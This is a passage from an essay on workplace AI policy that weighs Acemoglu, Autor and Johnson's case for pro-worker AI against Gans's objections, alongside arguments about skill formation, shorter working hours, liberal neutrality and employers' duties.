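Shen and Tamkin also measured learning only within about an hour, while a career's worth of skill takes years to build. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the difficulty as a gap between two kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but not across a whole workforce, while companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn. To detect lasting stunting, researchers would have to follow trainees for years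 and compare them with others who trained without AI. That comparison gets harder every year, as fewer people train without AI.

### Whether workers will keep their jobs

All these studies concern people who still have work, and labor enabling is a less safe assumption than when Furendal and Jebari wrote. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can now complete, about half the time, largely software-related tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A model that can do three days' work by itself still needs people to assign and check the work, but perhaps fewer than used to do it. Even with the much weaker tool they studied, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond calculated that the software company could have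 handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. The clearest warning so far comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap. Discussing the 2025 version of their research, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, pointed to rising interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work as other possible causes. Labor enabling probably still describes most jobs, but it is a doubtful forecast for entry-level ones, where people have usually acquired the skills that make them worth assisting.

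## Whether governments should steer workplace AI

Furendal and Jebari discuss what their distinction between augmentation and stunting implies for the labor market, and connect it to wider debates about the value of work and human wellbeing. The distinction does not settle who should prevent stunting, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that employers or unions would do better than governments.

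In other work, Furendal asks who should own companies. O'Neill and Furendal (2022), in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions*, revive a Swedish proposal from the 1970s for wage-earner funds, which would gradually move parts of the economy into democratically controlled ownership and give more people a share in companies' profits and decisions. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, considers options for the AI industry that range from publicly funded research and prizes to nationalization. He concludes that the faults of private ownership do not necessarily require abandoning it, and that the case for collective ownership is strongest if AI concentrates enough power to threaten just and democratic institutions. Collective ownership would not guarantee augmentation, since a fund run mainly for dividends could still buy technology that stunts workers.

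### The case for pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to influence which tools companies build and buy. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as know-how for particular tasks, and it earns high pay only if it is necessary and scarce. US air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

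Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three invented tools for aircraft mechanics. The "Automator" uses cameras on a worker's hard hat to direct her through each repair, so an airline can hire anyone willing to follow instructions. The "Assistant" suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, completes her paperwork and gives her realistic practice cases. "Liftoff" trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no established experts. The Automator closely resembles the dispatcher and the Assistant resembles the adviser, but they object to the Automator mainly because of pay. Mechanics' wages would fall even if robots never replaced them, because airlines would no longer need their training.

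Only Liftoff counts as unequivocally pro-worker, because the Assistant also helps novices compete with veterans. The same reasoning produces five categories of technology:

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine does its existing task better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
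| Automation: a machine takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A clip-on meter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Unclear |
| Task-creating: people get new kinds of work | Fiber-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

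"Augmenting" has yet another meaning here. A labor-augmenting tool makes people more effective at what they already do, regardless of how it affects the goods of work.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may not adopt pro-worker tools without help from the state, even if the tools would make them more productive, because managers may care more about how a firm divides its income than about how much it produces. Suppose a firm creates $100 million of value a year, of which $60 million goes to workers whose knowledge is hard to replace and $40 million to the owners. A machine that makes the workers replaceable reduces the total to $95 million and the workers' share to $50 million. The owners now receive $45 million, so they gain $5 million even though the firm produces less. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive.

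Developers then build what such customers want to buy. Start-ups do the same because they sell to the dominant AI firms or hope one will buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science that treats artificial general intelligence, a machine that exceeds all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal.

The argument about owners and workers has some empirical support, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. The broader claim, that firms invest too little in pro-worker AI, rests on anecdotes and what Acemoglu and colleagues call an informal assessment. They also assume that AI will usually be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is too unreliable to work alone. The longer tasks that AI has completed in METR's tests suggest that this assumption has weakened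 since they published in February 2026. If AI becomes reliable enough, some firms will automate because doing so is more productive, and there will be less market failure to correct.

They propose nine remedies. The first is for the government to use its buying power in health care and education. Public insurance programs paid for 43 percent of US health spending in 2023, so the government could set goals for how hospitals use AI and adjust what it pays nurse practitioners who work with it. Electronic health records are a precedent. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, they spread from about 10 percent of US hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. That suggests public money can spread a technology quickly, though adoption figures don't show whether the records made anyone's job better.

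Their other remedies are to build AI expertise within government, fund research on human-machine collaboration, hold prize competitions, tax labor and software more equally, enforce antitrust law, give workers a voice, protect the expertise that AI learns from, and loosen occupational licensing.

### When valuable skills and good jobs come apart

Acemoglu and colleagues say in a note that by value they mean only market value, not intrinsic or ethical value. A technology can therefore pass their test while creating a bad job. For example, driverless trucks might create a well-paid specialty in rescuing stranded vehicles by remote control, with specialists working alone at night while software records their every movement. The technology would create new and valuable expertise, but the job would have little community or privacy.

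A tool can also improve people's work without passing the test. The customer-support tool that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied spread the best agents' methods to newer agents. This makes it expertise-leveling and leaves its effect on the value of expertise unclear. Yet it reduced abuse from customers and may have taught the newer agents something lasting.

Acemoglu and colleagues rely on more than market value when they compare two workplace tools. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for custodial workers, recommends ways to remove a stubborn stain and uses computer vision to check that the job is complete. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technologically, but regard only Companion as potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to support workers' autonomy while Flex appears designed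 for monitoring and control. Their definition of pro-worker AI does not mention autonomy, though Furendal and Jebari count its loss among the bads of work. Acemoglu and colleagues also admit that employers might find Companion more profitable if they used it like Flex. If so, a government that wanted an approved tool to stay pro-worker would have to keep checking how employers used it.

### Gans's objection

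The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expanding workers' capabilities usually makes a skill more common, but a skill usually has to be scarce for its market value to rise. His main example is education. People who could read once earned a premium, which shrank as schools taught everyone else to read, but nobody concludes that universal education was bad for workers. Gans therefore regards expertise-leveling as plainly good, though he accepts that it can reduce the incomes of existing experts and possibly of workers as a whole.

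The contradiction is only partial, because demand for a skill can grow faster than its supply, as it does in the rapidly growing industry that Liftoff trains people for. But demand may not keep outpacing supply. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that today's trainees may one day resent a second version of Liftoff that trains their competitors even faster.

Whether a technology counts as pro-worker can depend on which workers are counted, as ride-hailing apps show. The apps removed the need to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, average earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average, while the number of drivers rose. Acemoglu and colleagues put that rise at around 60 percent, but the counts in their notes go from about 289,000 to about 780,000, an increase of 170 percent. They do not classify the apps as pro-worker, since existing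 drivers lost out, but they acknowledge that many more people gained a job they evidently preferred to the alternatives.

The goods of work help explain why Gans's example is persuasive. A person who learns to read well gains excellence, and may contribute more to society, no matter how many others can read. Only her pay, and perhaps her recognition, depends on the skill being rare. A fall in the price of a skill is therefore weak evidence that workers' lives have become worse, though it is still a serious loss for someone who relied on that price to pay a mortgage.

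Gans also objects that the remedies have no obvious connection to a specific market failure. This is too harsh on some of them. If taxes favor software over employees, equalizing the tax treatment removes a bias, and antitrust enforcement addresses dominant firms' influence on start-ups. The objection is fairer when applied to the proposal to loosen licensing, which would let nurse practitioners use AI to do more of what doctors do. This is expertise-leveling, a category whose benefits to workers are unclear, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

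AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post that draws on Gans, adds that technology's effects on jobs are messy and depend on millions of business decisions. This is a good reason not to let officials pick winning technologies decades ahead, but a weaker reason to leave current practices alone, since a regulator can limit the monitoring of bathroom breaks without predicting the future of AI.

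### Shorter hours and protected work

Spencer thinks policy should aim at shorter hours as well as better jobs. In *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, he contrasts a radical tradition with reformers such as Acemoglu and Johnson. The radical tradition holds that capitalism shapes technology, and it wants to free technology from the profit motive. The reformers want to redirect technology within capitalism to keep people at the center of work. They expect little loss of productivity, partly because much automation is only "so-so", their term for machines that replace people without doing the job much better.

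But people could also take higher productivity as free time. The claims handler who settles fifteen claims a day instead of ten could settle her original ten in five hours and twenty minutes instead of eight hours. Both tools allow this, so she could have the adviser and the shorter day. She would face a harder choice if the dispatcher were much faster than the adviser, because a short day of following instructions might then leave her better off than a long day of judging claims, provided she had something she wanted to do with the free time.

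Gheaus and Herzog accept that shorter hours would also weaken their case for fairness in the goods of work. But employers have little reason to use higher output to shorten hours without cutting pay unless workers can demand it or the law requires it. And someone who works under constant surveillance for five hours a day still has grounds for complaint.

A government could instead keep AI out of certain jobs so that people can go on doing them. The philosophers Carlo Cordasco and Carissa Véliz argue that shielding people from AI to protect meaningful work would be self-defeating. They may be right, because this protection could deprive workers of the good of contribution. Suppose software reads scans more accurately than radiologists, and the law forbids hospitals to use it. The radiologists keep their difficult task, but the ban leaves patients worse off. A radiologist who knew this could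 hardly see her work as a service to them.

This reasoning counts against keeping AI out of a job merely to preserve the job. It does not count against choosing the adviser over the dispatcher, since both use AI, or against making trainees practice without AI for a time if they will later need to notice its mistakes. Contribution is also only one of the goods of work, so a protected job might still offer skill and good company.

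### Neutrality about the good life

Liberal neutrality is the view that the state should not favor one conception of the good life over others, while perfectionism allows it to promote one. Policies that favor the goods of work can look perfectionist. Suppose one of the claims handler's colleagues sings in a choir and wants an undemanding job that leaves her energy for singing. She would happily accept the dispatcher for slightly higher pay. If the government taxes dispatchers to subsidize advisers, it makes her pay for other people's ideal of work. Her priorities are not eccentric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* notes that many scholars now question whether modern societies should treat work as a given.

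Pro-worker AI largely avoids this objection because money is useful for almost any plan of life. The market test is a poor guide to the quality of jobs, but its narrowness makes it easier for a neutral state to adopt. Many of the bads of work, such as injury, illness and constant surveillance, would make the singer's life worse too, so a state can try to prevent them without ranking her life against anyone else's. The objection therefore applies mostly to excellence, community and contribution.

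One reply is that the state would promote opportunities and leave people free to decline them. Autonomy's *AI as threat or friend to workers?* (2026) applies the capability approach, which judges a society by what people have the real freedom to do and be, and which requires the state to create the conditions for everyone to reach a threshold level of capability. The singer could then keep her simple job as long as others had a chance at skilled ones. But someone still has to decide which capabilities deserve public support. It is also hard to offer workers individual opportunities if a company installs one system for everybody.

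Another reply appeals to equality. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns describe justice in production as distributing work's benefits and burdens in a way that reflects people's status as moral equals. A government could then object to AI that gives engineers interesting tasks while subjecting warehouse pickers to surveillance, without claiming that interesting work is essential to a good life. This argument works well against unequal stunting but is weaker if AI makes everyone's job equally dull. It also requires some agreement about what counts as a benefit. Gheaus and Herzog can answer that very many people want these goods and cannot buy them, though the singer may reply that she is not one of them.

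Defenders of steering can also point out that governments already influence technology. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms. On its own, this justifies only equal taxes, not a tax advantage for skilled work. The argument is stronger for public hospitals and schools, where the state is the employer and has to decide how to design jobs. Even buying the cheapest software would affect the kind of working life its nurses and teachers could have.

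### Leaving the choice to employers

Private employers have no comparable duty to be neutral. Smids, Berkers and colleagues base the duty to design for meaningful work on beneficence, which *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* explains as doing good as well as avoiding harm. An employer knows the job in detail, can ask the staff what they want, and might even give one claims handler the adviser and the singer the dispatcher. It doesn't have to predict how AI will affect the whole economy, so AEI's doubts about planning have less force.

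This approach is weak on enforcement. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about managers' incentives, the people who have the duty can profit from ignoring it. A conscientious insurer may also lose customers to a rival with cheaper software. A moral duty is probably enough when the better design costs about the same. When it costs more, employers who want to meet the duty may need the law to hold their competitors to the same standard, for example by limiting monitoring or requiring firms to consult workers before introducing a new system.

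### Where the positions part

Gans also wants AI to benefit workers and mildly prefers technologies that increase labor's share of income. But he doubts that economists can identify such technologies in advance or have shown what the market gets wrong. Evidence could narrow that disagreement. If firms often reject tools that would raise output because the tools would strengthen workers' bargaining position, there is a market failure to correct. If the tools are just new and hard to find, even Acemoglu and colleagues would expect the market to catch up eventually.

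Judging a tool that makes a cherished skill common takes more than evidence about output. Acemoglu and colleagues would ask what happened to experts' earnings, while Furendal and Jebari's distinction raises the question of whether more people can now do excellent work. Spencer would add that people need not find all these goods at work, which is more plausible the shorter the working week is.

The dispute over neutrality is about what a government may do, even if it can predict a tool's effects perfectly. It can ban constant surveillance for the singer's sake as much as anyone else's. But if it taxes the dispatcher to protect her colleagues' chance to use their judgment, it must explain to her why their wish for demanding work should count for more than her wish for an easy job.
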